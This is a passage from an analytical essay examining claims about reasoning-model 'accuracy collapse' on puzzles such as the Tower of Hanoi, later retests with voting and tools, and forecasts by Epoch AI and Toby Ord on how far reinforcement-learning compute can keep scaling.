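The River Crossing results were very different. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable puzzles and found that Gemini reliably brought 100 pairs across with a four-person boat. It also had little difficulty with two-person boat puzzles, the kind on which Claude had failed with three pairs. The hardest case was five pairs with a three-person boat.

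The success with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because a four-person boat holds two complete pairs and no actor ever has to leave their agent. Two pairs row over, one pair brings the boat back, and these two trips repeat until everyone is across, after 197 trips. The model has to repeat a simple pattern but hardly has to search. With a three-person boat, it must separate actors from their agents at the right moments, and with five pairs, the most that can cross in such a boat, it has very little freedom in choosing moves. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, which is a problem for any chart that plots accuracy against it.

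Gemini's ease with the two-person boat is stronger evidence against Apple's interpretation. If another reasoning model of the same year can solve small crossings, Claude's failure on them was a weakness of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and perhaps of the prompt, rather than a limit of reasoning models in general.

### From failed puzzles to "fundamental barriers"

Shojaee and colleagues measured how often a handful of models, working without tools, wrote out a perfect list of moves for four puzzles. They hedge their statement about barriers with "may" and acknowledge that the puzzles cover only a narrow part of reasoning. Other passages are bolder. When they write that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds", they treat a failure to carry out a long procedure as a failure to reason.

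Marcus drew a much wider conclusion. He had argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise well within the range of their training data and badly outside it, and he thought the paper strongly confirmed this. If Claude and o3 couldn't solve a puzzle that a computer program had solved in 1957, he wrote, their chances of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) seemed "truly remote". He conceded that many people also fail with eight disks, but argued that AGI should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a computer. Mirzadeh, one of the paper's lead authors, told him that the argument wasn't about humans having no limits. Mirzadeh said the process the group had seen in the models' chains of thought was not logical.

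The essay had well over 150,000 readers by Marcus's count in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, and *The Guardian* ran an adaptation. Information Age's *Puzzles break advanced AI models, Apple research finds* opened with the "complete accuracy collapse" and the models' "fundamental limitations". According to VentureBeat, one entrepreneur said on social media that Apple had "just proved" that such models don't reason at all and only memorise patterns. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), who linked to Marcus's replies on his own blog, thought Apple's paper had received far more attention than it deserved, partly because of its title.

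Chan's main objection to Marcus was that only the system as a whole, which can include a code interpreter, has to be reliable at long calculations. He also said that a convincing argument for a fundamental limit should rest on a mathematical proof or a strong empirical trend, and should explain why the limit would persist as researchers worked on it. Marcus could reply that a model that needs a program to follow simple rules hasn't learned them properly, and the River Crossing transcript gives that reply some support.

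Apple's own results are evidence against a fixed limit. The puzzle size at which accuracy reached zero varied by model and was larger for models trained to reason than for their counterparts without that training, so reasoning training had already raised the threshold. All the reasoning models in the study came out in January or February 2025, so the experiments could not show whether the threshold would change with the next generation.

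## Long step-by-step tasks retested with newer models and tools

In Apple's experiments, a single illegal move failed the whole attempt, so a model could be very good at individual moves and still almost never finish a large puzzle. From September 2025 on, several groups investigated how much of the accuracy collapse came from small errors adding up, and whether newer models, voting or the ability to run code would remove it.

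### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of completing H steps is then pᴴ. Setting this to 0.5 gives the length of task that the model completes half the time:

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Chance of completing 1,023 steps (ten disks) |
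|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 36% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 90% |

An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it makes the manageable task ten times longer.

The formula also predicts a steep fall in the success rate on the Tower of Hanoi, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A model with 99.9% accuracy per move would solve the puzzle 77% of the time with eight disks, 36% with ten and less than 2% with twelve, even though it works the same way in each case.

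Apple's results only partly fit this. At a constant error rate, adding a disk roughly squares the success rate. DeepSeek's R1 solved eight disks in 18% of attempts, so it should have solved nine in about 3%, which could easily mean no successes in 25 attempts. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved seven disks in nearly 80% of attempts and should have solved eight in about 60%, yet it almost never did. Its error rate per move must have been higher with eight disks, so the assumption of a constant, independent error rate fails in the data that started the dispute.

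### Adding up numbers from a list

One reason for the failure is that mistakes can lead to more mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt gives each of 100 common words a whole number between −99 and 99. The model then receives one or more words per turn and adds their values to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both is 57.

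The group first tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any steps. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first word, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. The models could look up a number or add two numbers almost flawlessly, but they had trouble keeping track of the total while doing both.

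Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was on turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. This may happen because models are trained to continue text in a likely way, and more errors are likely to follow a history of errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect when the history was entirely correct, but errors lowered their accuracy too.

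Qwen3's thinking models did not have this weakness, even when every earlier answer was wrong. RL may have made them less likely to continue a pattern of wrong answers. Another possible explanation is that the set-up deleted their earlier chains of thought from the conversation, so less of their earlier output could influence them. Deleting old turns also helped the non-thinking models, which makes the second explanation plausible but does not rule out the first.

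The group also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 could add 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These figures are rough, since each model had only 20 to 50 test cases, but the differences are large for models released within months of each other. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one mistake in 10,000 words. DeepSeek's V3 could add no more than six words when it had to answer directly, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, could add over 100. RL doesn't account for the whole gap, because writing out the steps also helped ordinary models a great deal.

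Sinha and colleagues conclude that models fail at long tasks because they fail to execute a plan, and that this should not count as a failure to reason. This is true by design for their own task, since they supply the plan. It is a reasonable explanation of the Tower of Hanoi results, but not of Claude's failures on River Crossing, which came after too few trips for errors to accumulate.

### A million moves without a mistake

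In November 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, by Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, mostly at the company Cognizant, reported a perfect solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The group arranged the task so that errors could not accumulate, and used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without reasoning training.

Each call gave the model one step of the task, along with the rules, the current position, the previous move and a strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move of another disk. The model replied with one move and the resulting position, and a program passed both to the next call. Because the model saw no history of its answers beyond the previous step, self-conditioning could not build up.

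The system also put every move to a vote. It collected independent answers until one of them was three votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

where k is the required lead. With 99.9% accuracy per move and no voting, the chance of completing all the moves would be about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶. A required lead of two votes raises it to 35%, and a lead of three to 99.9%. The lead needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly more votes per step.

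Voting works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. When the researchers ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 positions, it got no position wrong both times. They also discarded badly formatted answers and those longer than 750 tokens, because answers beyond about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. One move still took 18 votes to settle because the model repeatedly read one of the stacks from the wrong end and took disk 14 for the top disk.

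People supplied the strategy, decided how much each call should do and what it should contain, and wrote the prompts and format checks. The model only had to apply a two-line rule a million times, which an ordinary computer program could do with very little computation. The run is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can find a solution, but it does show that a system built from such models need not go wrong after a few hundred steps. In a preliminary test on multiplication problems, Meyerson and colleagues also let the models divide the work themselves. With enough votes, the system got every five-digit problem and 95% of six-digit problems right.

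### Going in circles

Showing a model the current position is not enough. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (October 2025), Su, Marques and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 a tool for moving one disk at a time. The software blocked illegal moves and returned the new position after each legal one. This should have helped if the models had failed mainly because they lost track of the disks.

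Instead, the models failed at fewer disks than when they wrote out the whole solution at once. They kept returning to earlier positions and often repeated the moves they had made there. Su and colleagues concluded that when such models appear to reason, they are largely following high-probability patterns.

This is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, because the group tested only two models in the interactive set-up and ran each test once. The paper also repeats the mistaken token formula from Opus and Lawsen's joke paper, but the mistake doesn't affect the results because no response reached the token limit.

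Self-conditioning may be a better explanation. The models had their full move history in context, and they were the ordinary versions, without the reasoning training that seemed to protect Qwen3. Once the history contains a few rounds of the same loop, the most likely continuation is another round. Repeating the experiment without the history would test this. The million-move run left out the history but also supplied a strategy, so comparing the two experiments can't show which change mattered.

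### Mistakes that voting makes worse

The method behind the million-move run has a weakness. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested it on Checker Jumping, again with the strategy in the prompt and no tools. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on any move. In Checker Jumping, it made almost no errors on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few.

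On those moves, voting makes a wrong choice more likely, and one such move is enough to ruin the whole run. If the right answer has a probability of 40% and a single wrong answer has 60%, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of choosing correctly to 23%, and requiring a lead of ten lowers it to less than 2%.

O4-mini usually chose the right move but failed because it copied the board incorrectly, leaving out one letter in a long row of identical checkers. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra letter. The Tower of Hanoi avoids this problem because every disk has its own number. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, but did not test this.

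The remedy, also called LEAD, first has the model choose the next move several times independently and accepts the move if all the answers agree. If they disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead, both from the current position and from the one before it. The system discards predictions that contradict moves already made, then chooses the next move by vote. This works because a model can often handle a difficult position if it arrives there from an easier one. On its hardest move with 15 checkers per colour, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started at that position, 74% of the time starting one move earlier, and every time starting two moves earlier.

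The table shows how often GPT-5.2 solved the whole puzzle, in percent.

| Checkers per colour | Moves | One move per call | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 14 | 224 | 36 | 100 | 100 |
| 15 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 16 | 288 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| 17 | 323 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

With voting, GPT-5.2 nearly always solved the puzzle with 16 checkers per colour but never with 15. That pattern points to a few awkward positions rather than a general limit on complexity. The remedy, LEAD, needs a lot of computation, however. With 17 checkers per colour, it used about 43 million tokens per solution, or some 135,000 per move.

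### Nine puzzles and a hidden circuit

In other tests in 2026, newer models had to give complete answers without having the work divided for them. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing difficulty. All six failed on some of them, but at very different levels. GPT-5 Pro solved logic problems (finding true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions) up to Level 6, while most of the others began to fail at Level 3. But GPT-5 Pro failed the Tower of Hanoi at Level 4, which Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed. Only DeepSeek V3.2 solved the Rubik's Cube at Level 6. On River Crossing, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro still did well at levels where the other models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, often failed.

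Utsho and colleagues read the abrupt failures as a sign of brittle heuristics, because they expected true algorithmic reasoning to decline gradually with difficulty and pattern matching to fail abruptly. But their own paper uses the formula pᴴ, which produces an abrupt fall in the Tower of Hanoi even if the model has the same small chance of error on each move at every puzzle size. An abrupt fall therefore can't distinguish between the two explanations.

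*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) describes a test that separates understanding a problem from carrying out the work. The model has to find a hidden logical rule made up of many terms. Each term names one switch and three of 12 data bits, and is true when all four are on. The rule outputs 1 if an odd number of its terms are true. The model is given all the terms found so far and 32 examples with their outputs, and has to find the next term. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

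To solve this, the model can count the true terms in each example. The new term must be true wherever the known terms give the wrong output, so its three data bits are on in all of those examples. As the rule grows, the amount of checking increases even though the number of examples stays the same. With 255 known terms, about half of them switched on in each example, there are about 4,000 checks to make. A model that made one mistake per thousand checks would complete them all without error in less than 2% of attempts.

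The table gives the number of correct answers from OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, both at high reasoning effort.

| Known terms | Sol alone | Sol with code | Opus alone | Opus with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

At the largest size, Sol's success rate rose from 1% to 88% when it could write and run programs, and four of its six remaining failures were server errors. Koplow and colleagues describe the task as a test of reasoning outside the training data. Both models could nearly always write a program that found the answer, so they evidently understood the problem. Without tools, they probably failed at the thousands of small checks.

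An experiment with two small Qwen3 models supports this. After a model had solved one step with a program, the researchers left the program in view but no longer let the model run it. On the next step, accuracy was at most 0.4%, even with three chances to revise the answer. Apple similarly found that pseudocode in the prompt did not prevent the collapse.

### What remains of the collapse claim

Models working alone do collapse on long tasks, including models released well after Apple's paper. But any error rate above zero will cause a collapse if the task is long enough, in people as well as in models, so a collapse is weak evidence about whether a model can reason. The 2026 tests, like Apple's own results, are also evidence against a fixed limit, because the point of collapse varied by model and puzzle.

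These studies can't show how quickly the threshold is rising, because they used different tasks, prompts and scoring rules. They also don't show how much RL contributed, because the newer models differ from the older ones in many other ways.

The collapse largely disappears when a model can run code and a short program can do the task, as is the case for most of these puzzles. The type of tool matters, as the failure of the disk-moving tool shows. When each step takes judgement and no short program can do the task, voting is also harder to apply, because someone has to define a step and decide when two differently worded answers agree. Puzzles are a poor guide to how models will do on such work. A more direct measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time.

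## Epoch AI's forecast that training compute growth would slow within a year

Developers can do only as much RL as they can pay for. In May 2025, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, tried to estimate how soon that limit would matter. The RL stage had so far been cheap enough for developers to multiply its compute by ten within a few months. He argued that this growth couldn't last long, because RL would soon need as much compute as the largest training runs in existence.

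### What o1, o3 and R1 used

The growth rate came from a chart in OpenAI's presentation of o3, which plotted AIME scores against compute and put o3 at ten times the compute of o1. OpenAI released o3 four months after the full version of o1. The presenters didn't explain what the compute axis measured, but Josh You inferred that it was probably RL compute alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart already scored around 25% with about a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which would be very unlikely if the axis measured total training compute.

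OpenAI gave no absolute figure, so Josh You started from DeepSeek's R1, which had benchmark scores close to o1's. His colleague Ege Erdil estimated that R1's RL stage used 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which implied about 2 trillion generated tokens. These two figures are consistent. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes six, so 2 trillion tokens with R1's 37 billion active parameters come to 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

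However, the token count may well be too high. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps of 512 rollouts total 5.3 million rollouts. Even if every rollout had reached the highest length limit of 65,536 tokens, the total would be only 350 billion tokens, about a sixth of the estimate. The comparison is inexact because R1 had RL stages of its own.

Other reasoning models had used much less compute for RL. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used about 10²³ FLOP, under 1% of the compute used to pretrain its original base model, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used less than 10²⁰, under 0.01%. But both had already trained on reasoning written by other models, so they are a poor guide to how much compute is needed to build the first model that reaches a new standard. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in January 2025 that raising RL spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains.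 He added that companies were working to raise it to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

### Where the two lines meet

The largest training runs had passed 10²⁶ FLOP and were growing about fourfold a year. Tenfold growth every four months is a thousandfold a year. If t is the number of months after January 2025, the two quantities are

RL compute = 6 × 10²³ × 10^(t/4)

largest training runs = 10²⁶ × 4^(t/12)

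Setting them equal and taking logarithms gives

t = log₁₀(10²⁶ / (6 × 10²³)) / (1/4 − log₁₀(4)/12) ≈ 2.22 / 0.20 ≈ 11 months

The lines therefore meet in December 2025. Josh You allowed for tenfold growth every three to five months and expected them to converge by 2026. The table shows the calculation's result, in months, under other assumptions.

| RL compute in January 2025 (FLOP) | Tenfold every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 5 months | Every 7 months |
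|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²² | 11 | 16 | 22 | 35 |
| 6 × 10²³ | 8 | 11 | 15 | 24 |
| 6 × 10²⁴ | 4 | 6 | 8 | 13 |

At the four-month rate, a tenfold error in the starting point moves the date by only five months, so the R1 estimate need not be exact. The growth rate matters more, and it is based on a single pair of models. The last column uses the seven months from OpenAI's preview of o1 in September 2024 instead of the four from the full release, which moves the meeting point to January 2027.

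The growth of the largest training runs hardly affects the date when RL compute would catch up with their total compute. If they had stopped growing, this would have happened after nine months instead of eleven. Their growth matters a great deal afterwards, because RL compute can then grow only about as fast as the total. In practice, the slowdown should begin a little before that date, since RL is part of the total and has to leave room for pretraining.

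### "May slow" becomes "will slow"

Epoch AI forecast that if RL compute continued its tenfold growth, it would reach the scale of the largest training runs, perhaps within a year, and its growth would then slow to the general rate of about fourfold a year. On capabilities, Josh You wrote only that progress "may slow down after this point as well". He thought it very likely that o3 was not at the ceiling in either scale or capabilities.

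If scores rise with the logarithm of RL compute, each tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain. A thousandfold increase in a year brings three such gains, while a fourfold increase brings 0.6 of one, so slowing from the first rate to the second would cut the yearly contribution of RL compute by four fifths. But Josh You raised the possibility that most of the progress so far had come from better data and algorithms, in which case models could keep improving quickly.

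He also gave reasons why growth might stall sooner. Developers might run out of suitable hard problems, RL might not work well outside mathematics and programming, and finding a recipe that works might take so many experiments that the final training run is only a small part of the cost.

TechRepublic quoted the conditional passage in full, but under a headline that said innovations in reasoning models "will slow within 1 year". The article's opening described rapid gains as nearing "practical and economic ceilings". The headline presented a possibility as a prediction, and it applied the slowdown to innovation, which is close to the factor Josh You thought might keep progress going. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, by contrast, included the caveats about data and development costs and left open how long the gains would last.

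### A chart without units

Two months later, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, said it had already run RL "at pretraining scale". According to its model announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), xAI used a cluster of 200,000 GPUs and over ten times as much compute as before, and performance improved smoothly throughout.

A slide at the launch compared Grok 4 with Grok 3, released five months earlier. It showed equal pretraining compute for the two models, and about as much RL compute as pretraining compute for Grok 4. Taken at face value, this fits the forecast well. Tenfold growth in five months is at the slow end of Josh You's range, and RL had caught up with pretraining by July 2025, about five months earlier than in the basic calculation.

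The slide is weak evidence because its vertical axis had no labels. Lambert (2025), in *xAI's Grok 4*, warned against reading it as precise and also rejected the inference that it showed RL was already saturating.

Accounts of the launch disagree about what the tenfold increase was relative to. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* compares it with Grok 3, while R&D World reports that xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba claimed ten times the RL compute of any rival model. In the same report, Musk said that training as a whole had grown by another order of magnitude since Grok 3. But if the slide was to scale, total compute less than doubled, from 1.1 to 2 times the compute used for pretraining.

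"Pretraining scale" could also mean equal GPU time or equal FLOP. These differ because RL uses chips less fully than pretraining does, since much of the time goes to generating rollouts one token at a time. For its cost estimates, Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that pretraining achieves 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed and RL only 5% to 20%. At the midpoints of these ranges, the same GPU time yields half as many operations in RL. Epoch AI has also estimated that Grok 4 took 246 million GPU-hours and cost $490 million to train, but it cautions that xAI's statements are often vague, and the estimate doesn't divide the total between pretraining and RL.

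### GPT-5 and a later deadline

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, complicated the comparison with the largest runs. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argued that GPT-5 had probably needed less training compute than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first GPT model to need less than its predecessor. OpenAI seems to have started from a smaller model and used more compute for post-training, which is all training after pretraining, including RL. Until late 2024, developers had typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI roughly estimated that the new reasoning techniques gave the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute.

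The analysis also found that most leading models released in the two and a half years since GPT-4 had used less than three times its training compute. The largest training runs kept growing much faster but did not necessarily produce the best models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the pause to a shortage of GPUs and the discovery of cheaper ways to improve performance. For the leading models, RL compute would therefore catch up with the overall training compute trend at a lower level than in the May calculation.

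Epoch AI still expected the rapid growth of post-training to end, but now thought it couldn't last much more than another year. This moved the expected slowdown from about spring 2026 to autumn 2026 or a little later. The September analysis predicted that total training compute would then start growing quickly again, since OpenAI was about to bring many more GPUs online and had postponed larger runs mainly because it lacked time, data and compute for experiments.

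### DeepSeek's ten per cent

DeepSeek has published more than its American competitors, and its figures don't show tenfold growth every few months. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says post-training took 5,000 of the 2.788 million GPU-hours used for V3, or 0.2%. A year later, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reported that the RL budget of a successor was more than 10% of the pretraining cost. If that cost is close to V3's, post-training grew at least fiftyfold in a year.

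Most of this jump seems to have come at the start, with R1. If R1's RL stage used 20% as much compute as V3's pretraining in January 2025, a share somewhat above 10% in December means that DeepSeek's RL compute had hardly grown since. If the R1 estimate was too high, as R1-Zero's step count suggests, there was some growth. Either way, DeepSeek can't have come near tenfold growth every four months, which would have taken its RL compute from 6 × 10²³ FLOP to about 3 × 10²⁶ by December, a hundred times V3's entire pretraining.

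The forecast concerned the companies with the most compute, so this doesn't refute it. DeepSeek listed too little post-training compute as one reason open models lagged behind closed ones. It also reported that performance had improved consistently as the RL budget grew, and it expected more compute to help further. At DeepSeek, at least, RL compute stayed well below pretraining compute while the returns were still good.

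By 2026 it had become harder to say which training compute to count as RL. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training specialist models with RL, then replacing the final RL stage of V3.2's recipe with on-policy distillation, in which the model to be released makes its own attempts and learns from how the specialists would have continued them. This procedure generates rollouts as RL does, but without rewards for correct answers. The larger V4 model has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its pretraining needed about 10²⁵ FLOP by the rule of six operations per active parameter per token. That is three times as much as V3 needed, and a tenth of the 10²⁶ FLOP that the largest runs had exceeded by early 2025.

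### What 2026 added

The clearest claim that RL compute has overtaken pretraining compute comes from Cursor, a smaller developer that makes a coding tool. According to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a post by the marketing agency Digital Applied, Cursor disclosed that its model Composer 1.5 used more compute for RL than had gone into pretraining its base model. The post concludes that the same now holds at the leading laboratories. That doesn't follow, because a company that specialises an existing base model for programming has no reason to divide its compute the way a developer of general models does.

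RL compute may not need to match pretraining compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fitted a formula to training runs of small models to find the best split of a fixed compute budget. The best share for RL rose from about 20% for models with 50 million parameters to about 28% for those with 680 million. If a similar share were best for the largest models, growth in RL compute would slow to the general rate two or three months before RL matched pretraining. However, the largest models are thousands of times bigger than these, and the study limits its extrapolation to the range of compute it observed.

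The worry about training problems has so far led to higher spending. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on RL environments, simulated settings where models practise tasks and receive rewards. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis described the leading laboratories as intensely focused on scaling RL compute, but did not say what share of compute went to RL.

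The caveat about research costs has held up, and it also weakens the idea of a fixed ceiling. Epoch AI found that final training runs used a minority of research and development compute at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. Even if its total compute grew only fourfold a year, such a company could enlarge its RL runs for a while by moving compute away from experiments, though this would slow its research.

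It remains unknown whether RL compute growth at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic slowed when Epoch AI forecast it would. OpenAI disclosed the ratio between o1's and o3's RL compute, but not the absolute amount for either. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) still relied on OpenAI charts with the numbers removed from the compute axis, and called the data on RL scaling thin. It judged that RL had been a small fraction of the training cost of o1 and o3, and that developers had probably learned to use RL compute much more efficiently since then. A slowdown in compute would therefore be a poor predictor of a slowdown in capabilities.

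## Toby Ord's argument that reinforcement learning scales too poorly to continue

Epoch AI had forecast how fast developers could add RL compute, and in October 2025 Ord examined how much improvement that compute would bring. Using OpenAI's charts, he estimated that RL compute has to grow far more than inference compute to bring the same improvement. He argued that RL had seemed cheap to scale because developers had started with so little of it, and that the cheap increases were running out.

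### Half the slope

The estimate comes from OpenAI's two charts of o1's AIME accuracy, each of which covers about a hundredfold range of compute. Accuracy rises from roughly 20% to 80% over that range of inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% over that range of RL compute. Each tenfold increase therefore adds about 30 percentage points for inference compute and 16.5 for RL compute, which Ord rounds to half the inference gain. At those rates, going from 20% to 80% takes two tenfold increases in inference compute (100 times as much) or four in RL compute (10,000 times as much).

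On a logarithmic axis, halving the slope squares the multiple of compute needed for the same gain. The figure of 10,000 is rough. Without rounding, the o1 chart gives about 4,300. A chart from the launch of o3, which uses another version of the AIME, shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a ten-thousandfold increase in RL compute. That slope gives about 7,400.

By the same rule, ten times the RL compute should improve performance about as much as three times the inference compute. Ord checked this against o1 and o3, and found that o3, which used ten times as much RL compute, needed about a third as many tokens as o1 to reach the same score. OpenAI also reported that o3 did better than o1 at equal cost. GPT-5 had a similar threefold advantage over o3 on GPQA and on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. Ord says this would fit a further tenfold increase in RL compute, but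 OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-5's RL compute, so the comparison can't confirm the rule.

RL also made longer chains of thought worth paying for. Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.6, an ordinary chat model, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably derived from it. The reasoning model scored only somewhat better at the same number of tokens, and most of its improvement came from using chains about 30 times as long. Ord estimates that this first round of RL made training about 1% more expensive, while the longer chains made each answer 30 times as expensive.

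### A millionfold increase for one GPT generation

Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. To estimate how much RL would bring a similar improvement, Ord relied on two older studies, one by Andy Jones in 2021 and one by Epoch AI in 2023. Both had estimated that matching a hundredfold increase in training compute takes roughly a thousandfold increase in inference compute. That is three tenfold increases, and RL needs twice as many, so:

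100 × pretraining ≈ 1,000 × inference ≈ 1,000,000 × RL

Ord calls this an educated guess. The result is very sensitive to the two conversion rates, because they multiply each other in the exponent. If RL compute had to grow only one and a half tenfold increases for each tenfold increase in inference compute, the result would be about 32,000 instead of a million. If, in addition, inference compute were as effective as pretraining compute, it would be 1,000. Jones studied board games, and both studies are older than o1, so the exchange rate for reasoning models could easily be different.

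### What the next tenfold increase costs

The cost of more RL depends on how large a share of training it already is. If r is RL compute as a multiple of pretraining compute, raising RL tenfold multiplies the total by

(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

| RL before, relative to pretraining | RL after | Total training compute grows by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.09 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
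| 10 | 100 | 9.2 |

Ord uses the first row to illustrate the step from o1 to o3. He thought xAI had reached the third row with Grok 4, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to it. He estimated that RL compute had already grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training. If a run starts with equal amounts of RL and pretraining, another millionfold increase in RL would multiply the total by half a million, which Ord rounds up to a million. He estimates that scaling up a run the size of Grok 4's by that much would take five years of the world's electricity production.

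That rules out gaining a whole GPT generation from RL compute alone, but the next tenfold increase could still pay for itself, even on Ord's numbers. Suppose a company spends T on training a model, half of it on RL, and D on running it. Using ten times as much RL adds 4.5T to its costs. Tripling the length of every chain of thought should bring the same improvement, and adds 2D. RL is therefore cheaper if the company spends more than 2.25 times as much on running the model as on training it. Ord notes that the leading developers already spend more on deployment than on training. A further tenfold increase in RL would add 45T, so D would have to be more than 22 times the original training cost for RL to be the cheaper choice again.

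### One more jump, or two

Ord thought that a further tenfold increase in RL might bring one more jump in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, and that this would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". He gave no date for this. He expected later gains from additional compute to come from longer reasoning, which costs more per use. He also wrote that developers might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, since longer thinking gives a model more time without making it smarter.

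Ord is milder in the preprint version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, where he allows for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times as much RL and writes that developers "may be losing" that ability. In the comments on his October essay, he had agreed that the original sentence sounded stronger than he intended. He told a critic his main claim was that compute would contribute less to AI progress than before unless someone found a new way to scale it. He expected progress to slow, but treated that as a separate question that also depended on investment and on whether AI would speed up its own development.

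So Ord's forecast is about the price of further gains. It doesn't imply a maximum score for RL, and he credits RL with having taken systems past human level in games. Steady improvement after 2025 is compatible with his argument if developers paid heavily for it.

### One bit per attempt

A month before the October essay, Ord proposed in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also published, that RL has poor returns because a model gets so little information from each attempt. In pretraining, by contrast, the model learns at every position which token came next. With a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, this could provide up to about 16 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. A model that already predicts text well gains less, and Ord estimates the gain at about 3 bits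 per token for most of pretraining.

A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit of information per attempt, however long the attempt is, so the maximum per token falls as tasks get longer. Ord took 10,000 tokens as a reasonable attempt length for models of o1's generation, which gives at most 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For software tasks that take a person more than an hour, he guessed a million tokens per attempt, which gives 3 million times less than in pretraining.

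Even one bit is the best case. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information in the result is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time, 0.47 bits at 10%, 0.08 at 1% and 0.01 at 0.1%. Ord mentioned the point in a footnote, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel developed it in November 2025. He compared RL with showing the model the right answer. For a one-token answer, that provides −log₂ p bits, which grows as the success rate p falls. At a success rate of 1% it is 6.6 bits, about 80 times as much as RL provides.

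Patel also argued that each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes roughly the same amount of compute. A model that starts at one success in 100,000 attempts would therefore get almost no information from the reward for most of its training. RL becomes informative only after something else, such as pretraining or practice on easier problems, has raised the success rate well above 1%. He thought this explained why RL seemed only to bring out abilities that the base model already had.

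The information argument has a gap, which a reader pointed out in the comments on Ord's October essay. If RL needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining at every stage, its curve on a logarithmic axis would sit further to the right but have the same slope:

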